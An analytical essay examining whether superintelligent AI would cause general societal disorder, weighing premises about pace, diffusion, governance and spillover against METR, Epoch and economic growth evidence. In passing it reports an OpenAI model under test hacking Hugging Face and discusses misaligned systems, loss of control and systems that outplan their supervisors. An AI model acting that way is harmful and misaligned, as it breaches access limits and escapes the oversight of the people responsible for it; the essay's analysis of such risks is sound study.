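# Would superintelligent AI cause general societal disorder? The premises, the evidence and what can be tested

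## What the claim says and which premises it needs

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has shown that such a system exists. The idea dates back to at least the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine". Much of the debate about superintelligence concerns human extinction or the loss of human control. A separate claim is that superintelligence would cause general societal disorder: governments that can no longer govern, mass unrest, and lasting failures of power, water or payments in many places.

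Think tanks and campaigners have both made versions of this claim. *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a short commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, names destabilisation and possible state collapse as the main risk from AI, ahead of machines that set out to kill people. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* is a chapter of a longer paper against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. It says powerful AI will "dramatically undermine our society and civilization", and also predicts war and loss of control.

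State collapse, social breakdown and the loss of human control over AI are different outcomes. Neighbours can go on feeding each other when a state collapses, and hospitals can stay open when people lose control of AI. The claim's terms therefore need to be defined before any evidence can count for or against it.

### Superintelligence

A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. *Hyper intelligence*, an entry from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, similarly describes a system that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all" domains of interest. That phrase excludes systems that outperform people only at a limited set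 of tasks, such as a superhuman chess program.

Other definitions are less demanding. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill the two US legislators announced in September 2026, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. It also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The second criterion may suit a ban, but it is useless for this question because anyone who uses it to argue that superintelligence could bring down a government assumes the conclusion. Here the term has to refer only to cognitive ability and leave the social consequences open.

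Experts disagree widely about when superintelligence might arrive. CBS News reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates one to ten years, while Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks AI needs years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills. The date affects how long institutions have to prepare, but it doesn't directly affect what superintelligence would do once it existed.

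### General societal disorder and its neighbours

General societal disorder is a lasting breakdown of public order, government or essential services across many sectors and places at once. There is no natural cut-off for how long the breakdown must last or how many sectors and places it must affect. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to set a numerical threshold even for civilisational collapse, which is more drastic.

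British emergency planning gives some sense of the lower boundary of general societal disorder. In the Cabinet Office's *Public disorder*, an entry in the UK's register of national risks, the reasonable worst case is rioting, looting and arson in several urban areas, and a larger variant has disorder at many sites across the country. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Supplementary Written evidence*, given to Parliament in April 2026, describes a scenario in which such unrest lasts for days and stretches police and courts. Neither scenario includes the loss of electricity, water or payments. Planners use "disorder" as police do, to mean rioting and similar unrest. "General" disorder has to mean much more than that, roughly failures in several essential sectors, over most of a country or in several countries, for months.

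Four related terms are easy to confuse with general societal disorder. *Disruption* is damaging change that institutions still contain. *Collapse* is the loss of the institutions and services a society needs, without recovery in the near term. After a period of disorder, by contrast, the same government may regain control. *Disempowerment* means that humans lose effective influence over what happens to them, which can occur in an orderly society. *Extinction* means that no humans are left.

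Scholars also disagree about how to define collapse. Researchers often define it as a social simplification, in which hierarchies flatten or systems of government break up. The University of British Columbia article *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* objects that this definition would include the end of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century, which most people would celebrate. It proposes defining collapse instead as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet its population's basic needs. The second definition suits the AI question better, since AI might well redistribute power on a huge scale while everyone's basic needs are still met.

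Sienicki and Sienicki separate three extreme endpoints, all of them permanent:

1. Human extinction, in which every living member of *Homo sapiens* has disappeared.
2. Irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people may survive but have lost for good the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
3. Permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and every realistic means of getting it back, possibly amid material prosperity.

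General disorder is not on this list, because a society may recover from it. Under the same scheme, such a breakdown counts as recoverable disruption or catastrophe unless something else makes the loss permanent.

### Four hard cases

If a regime used AI to watch every citizen and stop every protest before it started, most people would call it a catastrophe. It would not be disorder, though, because a despotic state, unlike an absent one, keeps order. This is the extreme case of mass surveillance and manipulation, which Keep The Future Human lists among the likely uses of AGI. Such a regime may not even disempower humanity as a whole, since the ruling clique keeps its influence, and Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how their notion of human agency should treat unequally distributed agency.

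Extinction could happen without general disorder. If something killed everyone within hours, there would be no time for services to fail and crowds to gather. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that extinction could occur without a separate stage of collapse. An estimate of extinction risk therefore doesn't give a probability of disorder. One such estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who according to CBS News put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10%.

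A riot in one city meets none of the definition's criteria. The British disorder of summer 2024 comes closer. After the murders of children in Southport, misinformation mobilised people across the country. Within days, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council, there was large-scale violence in multiple towns and cities, including attacks on asylum hotels, mosques and libraries. The disorder was fairly widespread, but it counts as disruption rather than general disorder because it was short and stayed mostly within one sector, policing and the courts, which kept working under huge pressure.

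A pandemic is the most instructive case because it can be widespread and long-lasting and affect many sectors at once. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a "disease X" scenario in which half the population falls ill and health and social care face raised demand for several years, and rates its impact "catastrophic", the top score. If governments keep governing and essential services keep running, as they broadly did in Britain during COVID-19, this too is disruption rather than disorder. Whatever a shock's extent, duration and number of sectors affected, whether it becomes disorder depends on whether institutions contain it.

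The four cases also show that disorder and existential catastrophe (any of the three permanent endpoints) can each happen without the other. A country or continent might go through years of breakdown and recover, and humanity might hand over its influence through a series of sensible decisions without any unrest. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI risk builds up gradually, describes two such scenarios. In the one it attributes to Kasirzadeh, AI systems erode economic and political systems until a sequence of events brings irreversible collapse, and disorder is a plausible stage of that process. In the other, human influence over key systems wears away as AI overtakes human experts in one domain after another, which could happen with or without disorder.

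Some simple probability accounting makes the consequence exact. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome into a part that involves a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a part that does not. With general disorder, D, in the place of that catastrophe, and E for an existential outcome, the same identity reads:

P(E) = P(D) × P(E | D) + P(E and not D)

To use invented numbers, if disorder had a 20% chance and one case in fifty led to a permanent endpoint, the first term would be 0.4%. Someone could then be very worried about disorder and hardly worried about extinction by that route. Conversely, an argument for sudden extinction or quiet disempowerment belongs in the last term and does not change P(D). Evidence for one outcome supports the other only with a further argument about P(E | D), which writers seldom give.

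### How an observer would recognise it

Several signs of disorder can be measured: riots and deaths from political violence; hours without electricity, water, communications or payments; excess deaths (deaths above the number normally expected for the period); the share of taxes due that a state still collects; and the share of its police who can still respond to a call.

Most of these measures can mislead on their own because they can worsen without general disorder. Excess deaths climb in a pandemic even when institutions contain it. Outage hours jump in a national power cut even if engineers restore supply within days, though the UK government expects such a cut to bring down water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications in quick succession. Riot counts were high in Britain in summer 2024. Tax and policing capacity are more relevant because they measure the ability to contain a shock,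 which can fail without visible unrest. The National Police Chiefs' Council describes a cyber attack that forces police across the UK off their core systems, with severe disruption for several days and degraded service for perhaps months. The state would lose some control in that scenario even if nobody rioted. A finding of general disorder would need several of these measures to worsen together, in many places, for months.

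Official risk scores are a poor measure of general disorder. The UK government rates impact on seven dimensions (human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment), and the most severe consequences drive the rating. A hazard can therefore score high without causing failures in most dimensions, whereas general disorder requires many failures at once. The magnitudes are also modest. In one cyber-attack scenario, "moderate", the middle grade, means at most 200 deaths, 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

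The government classes AI as a chronic risk, one that erodes the economy, security or way of life over years, and assesses such risks by a different method instead of placing them on that scale. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, adds that a government department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. So there is no official number for AI that can be compared directly with those for riots and pandemics.

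All these measures also detect disorder only after it has begun. Until then, researchers have only proxies, which are things they can measure now in place of something nobody can yet observe. For example, the time a police force takes to recover from an ordinary cyber attack is a proxy, possibly a poor one, for how it would cope with a far more capable attacker.

### Five premises

Assembled from its various versions, the argument for general disorder runs like this:

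1. Very capable AI arrives, and people use it widely.
2. Change outruns adaptive capacity, the ability of institutions and people to contain a shock and recover from it.
3. At least one harmful pathway operates: weakened government, loss of work, or attacks and uncontrolled systems.
4. Harms spread between sectors.
5. Countermeasures fail.

**Arrival and use.** The first premise combines two events that could be decades apart, the invention of a technology and its diffusion (its spread into actual use). A superintelligence that isn't connected to anything has little effect on the labour market. *Why do we need social singularity?* makes this objection to scenarios that assume unhindered technical progress, arguing that technology develops inside a society and that leaving the society out is an unrealistic simplification. The objection is strong for unemployment, which requires millions of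 adopters, but weaker for attacks, where a single system with the right access might be enough.

**Pace.** The Foundation for American Innovation holds an extreme version of the second premise, in which five thousand years of economic history are compressed into a couple of months. If the same change took fifty years, much of the argument would no longer hold. Jehn makes the general point in *A living literature review on societal collapse* that the risk of collapse depends on a society's adaptations as well as its problems. Aviation, nuclear energy and finance all eventually acquired standards and regulators. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that these precedents prove institutions can adapt, but argue that the precedents don't settle whether institutions will adapt to AI fast enough.

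A pathway is a causal sequence from an AI capability to a harm. The third premise holds if at least one pathway works. The attack pathway involves uplift, which is the increase in what a person or group can do with AI help. The uncontrolled-system pathway involves misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The two pathways have different remedies because a perfectly obedient system gives a malicious user even more uplift.

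**Spread.** Without the fourth premise, the argument supports only a list of separate troubles, not general disorder. Advocates leave out this premise most often. Keep The Future Human gives readers three questions to ask about each harm: whether AGI would allow it at a scale not otherwise possible, whether anyone would benefit from causing it, and whether existing institutions would prevent it. Those questions test the third and fifth premises, but not whether trouble in one sector would bring down the next. That could happen in Britain, for example, where the police act as the fallback for social care, health and fire services, so a surge in demand for any of these adds to police work. Sectors that depend on the same AI model could also fail simultaneously without one failure causing another, and this counts as spread for the purposes of the argument.

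**Countermeasures.** The fifth premise, about countermeasures, overlaps with the second, about adaptive capacity. Adaptive capacity is a society's general ability to cope, while countermeasures are deliberate steps against particular harms, such as testing a system before release, shutting it down, keeping backup generators or paying displaced workers an income. Both often depend on the same officials, budgets and communications. A regulator who has fallen behind is also more likely to fail to shut a system down in time, so evidence that regulators are slow should not be counted separately for each premise.

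Refuting any one premise defeats this argument. It would not show that disorder is impossible, since disorder might still come by another road.

### "Could", "would probably" and "would"

The claim that superintelligence *could* cause general disorder means that the five premises might all hold. A coherent mechanism for each step is enough to support it, provided nothing known rules that mechanism out. The probability may be very small. The lowest likelihood band in the UK register covers events with a chance below 0.2%, and the government still plans for them. Saying that superintelligence *would probably* cause disorder requires a probability above 50%, and saying that it *would* requires near certainty. British intelligence analysts use a yardstick that ties words to percentages, and "almost certain" begins at 95%, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

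An author's wording alone doesn't reliably show which of these they mean. On that same yardstick, a probability of 5–25% is "highly unlikely", but the risk register guide labels the 5–25% chance of a disease X pandemic "High".

The question asks what superintelligence *would* do, so it takes its arrival as given. If one also grants its wide use, four premises remain. If each has an 80% chance, conditional on those before it, the conclusion has a 41% chance, which is too low to say that superintelligence would probably cause general disorder. Even odds require about 84% for each premise, and 95% overall requires nearly 99% for each. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises in the same way in his argument about power-seeking AI. Long chains can make a conclusion look less likely than it is if people forget that each probability is conditional on the earlier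 premises. For example, countermeasures are much more likely to fail if change has already outpaced institutions. The later premises therefore need careful estimates, and 90% may be defensible for some of them, but their being possible doesn't make the conclusion probable.

Yet Keep The Future Human takes roughly that step. Its headline uses "will", but nine of the twelve harms listed beneath it "could" happen. Only two, the disruption of labour and the concentration of power, have "would" or "would likely" as the main verb. Twelve possible harms may well make it probable that at least one of them happens, but they don't make it probable that several combine into a lasting breakdown across sectors.

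A formal risk analysis is the usual way to close such a gap. It breaks a harm into explicit steps and estimates the likelihood or severity of each by a stated method. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps but deliberately assign no numbers, so they conclude only that AI could contribute to the endpoints they describe.

### Superintelligence and the systems that come before it

Nearly all the evidence anyone can gather today concerns AI weaker than superintelligence. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the danger lies there anyway, because AI can start flattening institutions without surpassing human level, so the upheaval will be well under way before superintelligence arrives. If that is right, weaker AI would cause the general disorder, and superintelligence would arrive too late to be the cause. It would also encounter institutions that the first wave had either worn down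 or left better prepared.

Evidence about weak systems also does not apply to stronger ones without further argument. Some present failures come from incompetence, and a more capable system would make fewer of them. Other dangers, such as a system that can outplan the people supervising it, may barely appear in today's models. Sienicki and Sienicki rank claims by how far they are from direct evidence, starting with observed mechanisms, then plausible extrapolations, then existential outcomes. They hold that each step away from the evidence needs its own assumptions. They agree that a specialised system in wide use can do serious systemic harm without superintelligence, but they deny that this shows present systems can produce a permanent endpoint.

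In 2026, an AI model under test at OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is direct evidence that the third premise can hold, on a small scale, for systems well short of superintelligence. It is not evidence for or against the fourth premise, which concerns whether such an intrusion would spread from one company to the services a society depends on.

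## Whether change would come faster than society can adapt

The second premise compares how fast AI changes what people and organisations do with how fast institutions can adjust. Most of the argument is about the first rate, and it often mixes up three speeds: how fast models become more capable, how much faster AI makes research on better AI, and how fast AI spreads into use. A laboratory could double the ability of its models in four months while the tax office and most hospitals carried on as before, so we can infer little about one speed from a high figure for another.

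### Billions of artificial workers

In a Foundation for American Innovation commentary, Samuel Hammond forecasts five thousand years of economic history in a couple of months. He argues that once AI is better than every human expert, its owners can copy it into billions of artificial workers. In the Solow model, a standard economic account of growth, doubling both labour and capital (machines, buildings, equipment) doubles output. Hammond adds that "the limiter will be capital".

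He gives no numbers, but a textbook version of the model shows how much that limiter matters. Let output Y depend on capital K and labour L:

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Doubling both labour and capital doubles output, Y. Multiplying labour by ten while capital stays fixed multiplies output by 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. Multiplying labour by a hundred multiplies output by about 22. Output grows more slowly than labour because each worker, human or artificial, has less equipment to work with.

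Nine artificial workers for every human one, all usefully employed, would make the economy about 4.6 times larger, which would take about 52 years at an ordinary growth rate of 3% a year. If that growth happened within months, it would be enough to satisfy the premise, but it is far short of five thousand years.

Capital would not stay fixed. In the same formula, tenfold labour also makes an extra unit of capital 4.6 times as productive, so investors would have a strong reason to build more. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the lead time for new power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years, ignoring permits. In its toy example, automated factories take two years to produce more automated factories, three quarters of the factories are used only for this, and the stock doubles about every two and a half years, which is a sixteenfold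 increase in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think peak rates could be far higher, and point out that fruit flies can double their biomass in under a week. This shows that physics permits such a rate, but not that an economy would reach it.

The formula also favours Hammond because it lets plentiful labour make up for scarce capital fairly easily. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks with "weak links", meaning that doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. In their model, growth accelerates remarkably slowly even when machines do most tasks, because the tasks that people still do limit total output. Even if machines did nine tenths of the work instantly and everyone moved to the remaining tenth, output could rise tenfold at most.

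The speed of change therefore depends heavily on which tasks AI takes over. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production, in which machines build more machines, would raise growth dramatically across a wide range of models. Automating research alone may not have that effect. In an analysis by RAND, a US research institute, an economy with fully autonomous AI is three times as large by 2045 as one in which AI only assists people. Over twenty years, that gap amounts to five or six percentage points of extra growth a year. This would be an extraordinary boom, though far slower than Hammond's couple of months.

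### A century of research in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in much more detail for a slower pace of change. They expect a century's worth of technological progress within a decade of AI matching human researchers.

Their argument starts from growth rates. Worldwide human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model at a given level of ability falls roughly tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers at a given level of ability grow 25-fold a year. While AI does little of the world's research, this growth hardly affects the total, but once AI does as much research as humans, it would drive most of the total's growth.

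They then ask how much extra research a century in a decade would need, using an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, accounts for duplicated work when many researchers work in parallel. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. To make technology progress ten times as fast, effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep pace with the harder problems. Together, the jump and ten years of this growth multiply effort by about 620. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. This is still far more than required after they add another factor of ten for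 slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment.

The size of the margin depends on the equation. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with a version in which extra researchers run out of useful things to do in parallel, because experiments have to follow one another. In this version, ten million times the research effort raises technological growth to about 20% a year, which is only slightly more than their tenfold speed-up requires, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" on this version. It depends mainly on whether thinking can replace experiments, which it probably can in mathematics and much of computer science, but much less so in drug trials.

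In a faster variant, AI improves its own software, with each generation designing a better one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that this process would accelerate. That would happen only if doubling the research effort at least doubled the software's performance, many times in a row. Otherwise each improvement would be smaller than the last, and the process would gradually stop.

Their most useful point about disorder is that people don't speed up when technology does. They imagine the technology of 1925–2025 arriving in ten years, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours and President Kennedy taking 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. This is like living through the century at normal speed with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutional schedules can be just as rigid. During the pandemic, the US drug regulator held a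 key vaccine meeting almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' notice. The worry would still apply if technology sped up only three or four times. But it depends on the new technologies leaving the laboratory, because unread papers on new materials put no strain on a government.

### How fast models are becoming more capable

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. The online analysis *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts more recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

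Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra had forecast in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative. In May, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, and called measurements above that unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already acknowledged that the organisation was running out of hard tasks.

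The trend also depends on how task length relates to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the earlier growth in horizons somewhat overstates progress. The growth of 2026 is less affected, because above half an hour his difficulty curve is close to the straight line that METR assumes.

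A second measure gives a broadly similar result. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, on which the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. If the rule still holds, the horizon is doubling about every four months.

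These results all come from tasks with a clear right answer. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, used much longer tasks, including some that call for judgement. Progress on checkable tasks remains exponential. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models were "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier were clearly below it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the results.

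Naam, a sceptic of the forecasts, thinks the gap between AI models' performance on benchmarks and on ordinary work is enormous. He calculates that on real tasks inside AI companies, models succeed 80% of the time only on jobs of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

This matters for the speed premise if the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) accepts that models face a "messiness tax" in the real world, but suggests that it may shorten the tasks they can handle by a constant factor. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if task length doubles every four months, real work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months but follow the same curve. Naam replies that the gap is widening,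 because OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, they went from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which means the length of task they could complete at that modest success rate roughly doubled or more in seven months. Naam uses a stricter threshold of 80% success. Even that is low for work that nobody checks, so his figure is probably the better guide to how soon an office could hand a job over entirely.

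### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At that point Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

Newer evidence has superseded that finding. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times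 as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. The newer estimate is higher because it includes unreleased models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Anthropic staff who use the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats such polls as very weak evidence. One person's faster coding doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

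The estimated doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis. The baseline period may have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam describes, find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders also can't check the main evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

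People differ more in the forecasts they draw from the report than in how they read it. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the work and it isn't confident. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors without human help, possibly less than a year away. METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

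People remain central at OpenAI. Its agents succeed at 79% of tasks for monitoring a training run, 35% of those for launching one and 25% of those for writing the code that serves models to users. This is the weak-links pattern within a single company. A doubling of research pace is a serious finding, but by itself it halves only the time until a given model exists, not the time a hospital needs to start using it.

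### How fast AI is spreading into use

The share of US firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. If that pace of about six percentage points a year held, half of US firms would use AI in a little under five years.

AI use can grow without matching gains, though. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software, where one would expect AI to help most. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. People still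 have to decide what to build, test the software and find users.

These rates are fast by historical standards. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that electric lighting and the home computer each took 30 years to reach half of households, and that electricity's largest effects on productivity took 40 years. The comparison somewhat overstates how fast AI is being adopted, because a firm can count as a user when one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, which is a much smaller commitment than wiring a house.

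Use is growing much faster inside the AI companies. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% in a month. But these researchers have the best access and the most enthusiasm, and they don't pay for the agents themselves.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will spread slowly. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did.

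"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people and organisations adopt the products, and use then spreads and deepens as organisations change around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage. Passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because the daily work is different from answering exam questions.

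A model that can do a task may not do it reliably. Developers often have to make it reliable through experience in the real world, which they can't rush when mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took many years of cautious testing for this reason. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis shows the risk of haste in medicine. When hospitals deployed it, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

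Adoption is slower still, because organisations have to change. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they had redesigned the building and the flow of work around electric power and trained people to work that way, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think better models won't remove these limits, because the limits come from people, law and organisations. If so, the second premise is probably false, because institutions would have roughly as much time to adapt as they had with earlier technologies.

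Part of the reply is that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could plan a factory's reorganisation, write the software and train the staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to design robots and manage the people who build them. They add that slow regulators may not be able to hold growth back, because if a few countries allow very rapid growth, the others will see what they are missing. Windows on Theory takes the rapid growth in everyday use of AI as a sign that its abilities already extend beyond the laboratory.

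Another objection is that some effects, such as attacks, don't require AI to be widely adopted. AI companies can also use their own models to build better ones without waiting for anyone else. This is right, but it supports the premise only for effects that don't depend on wide adoption.

So far the adoption figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor better than Hammond. AI use and code output have grown, but profits and software releases haven't kept pace. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for superintelligence, which would by definition be better than people at most of the planning and judgement that now makes reorganisation slow. It would still need permissions, equipment and the consent of the people involved, so its diffusion might take years, where electricity's took decades. Diffusion within months looks very unlikely outside software.

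### Whether today's laboratories could build superintelligence

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, thinks society has much longer to adapt than any of this implies. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence. He says nobody knows how to make such a machine or whether it is possible, and scaling up large language models won't be nearly enough. He regards the hope that models will write ever better versions of themselves as an old science-fiction idea that lets believers avoid the technical details. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

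One of his readers objected, citing ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can always solve. The best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9% with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of the task. Another reader answered that benchmarks are neatly packaged and don't measure raw intelligence. The difference between the two September scores somewhat supports that answer.

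Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reports that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic has shortened the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim. Even if the claim is true, proofs are ideally suited to machine checking, and superintelligence requires ability across many other kinds of work.

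Newport is right that nobody has published a method for building superintelligence, and METR's judgement tasks suggest that something important is still missing. His case is weaker on self-improvement, which has now been measured, though incompletely. The "many, many key technical innovations" may also take less time than that phrase implies if AI helps to make them. If he is right, the first premise fails for the current laboratories, and institutions get practice at adapting as weaker AI gradually spreads.

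### What rate of diffusion would count

The share of firms that use AI is a poor test of the premise, because it would reach 100% if every firm bought one subscription. A better measure is the share of essential work (payments, benefit claims, hospital scheduling, network control) that AI does without a person checking it. No published data series seems to track that.

The lead times above suggest a threshold, though any threshold is a judgement. If unchecked AI went from doing a small part of that work to doing most of it in several sectors within about three years, this would count strongly for the premise. Three years is about as long as a single power plant can take to build, and probably less time than most governments need to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. If the same change took twenty or thirty years, it would count strongly against the premise, since societies absorbed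 electricity and the computer at that pace without general disorder. If it took five to ten years, the answer would depend on the institution.

The existing figures can serve as proxies until someone measures the right thing. Suppose that by the end of 2028 models can do week-long tasks, yet adoption by US firms is still rising six percentage points a year, the share of companies reporting an effect on profit is still near 37%, and output of finished software still lags far behind output of code. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would then have passed a hard test. If profits and software releases jumped instead, the weak links would be limiting output less. Economic growth figures would confirm this only later. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets the threshold for "explosive" growth at 30% a year, a rate at which output doubles in under three years.

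If today's flawed AI systems spread quickly, that would be strong evidence that more capable ones could spread at least as fast. Slow spread would be weaker evidence that society would have time to adapt, because some of the delay comes from faults that a superintelligence would not have.

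## Whether governments would lose the ability to govern

Slow adaptation doesn't by itself produce disorder. A tax office can lag years behind the technology around it and still collect most of what people owe. Samuel Hammond's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) gives a detailed account of how AI could turn a slow government into one that can no longer govern. "Leviathan" was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace.

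### From cheap AI to a weak state

Hammond starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding people to deal with, bargaining with them and checking that they keep their word. He argues that governments, like companies, exist partly to save these costs. A factory's neighbours could in principle negotiate with its owner about the smoke, but a government can more easily tax it. If AI changes transaction costs greatly, institutions that suited the old costs will no longer fit.

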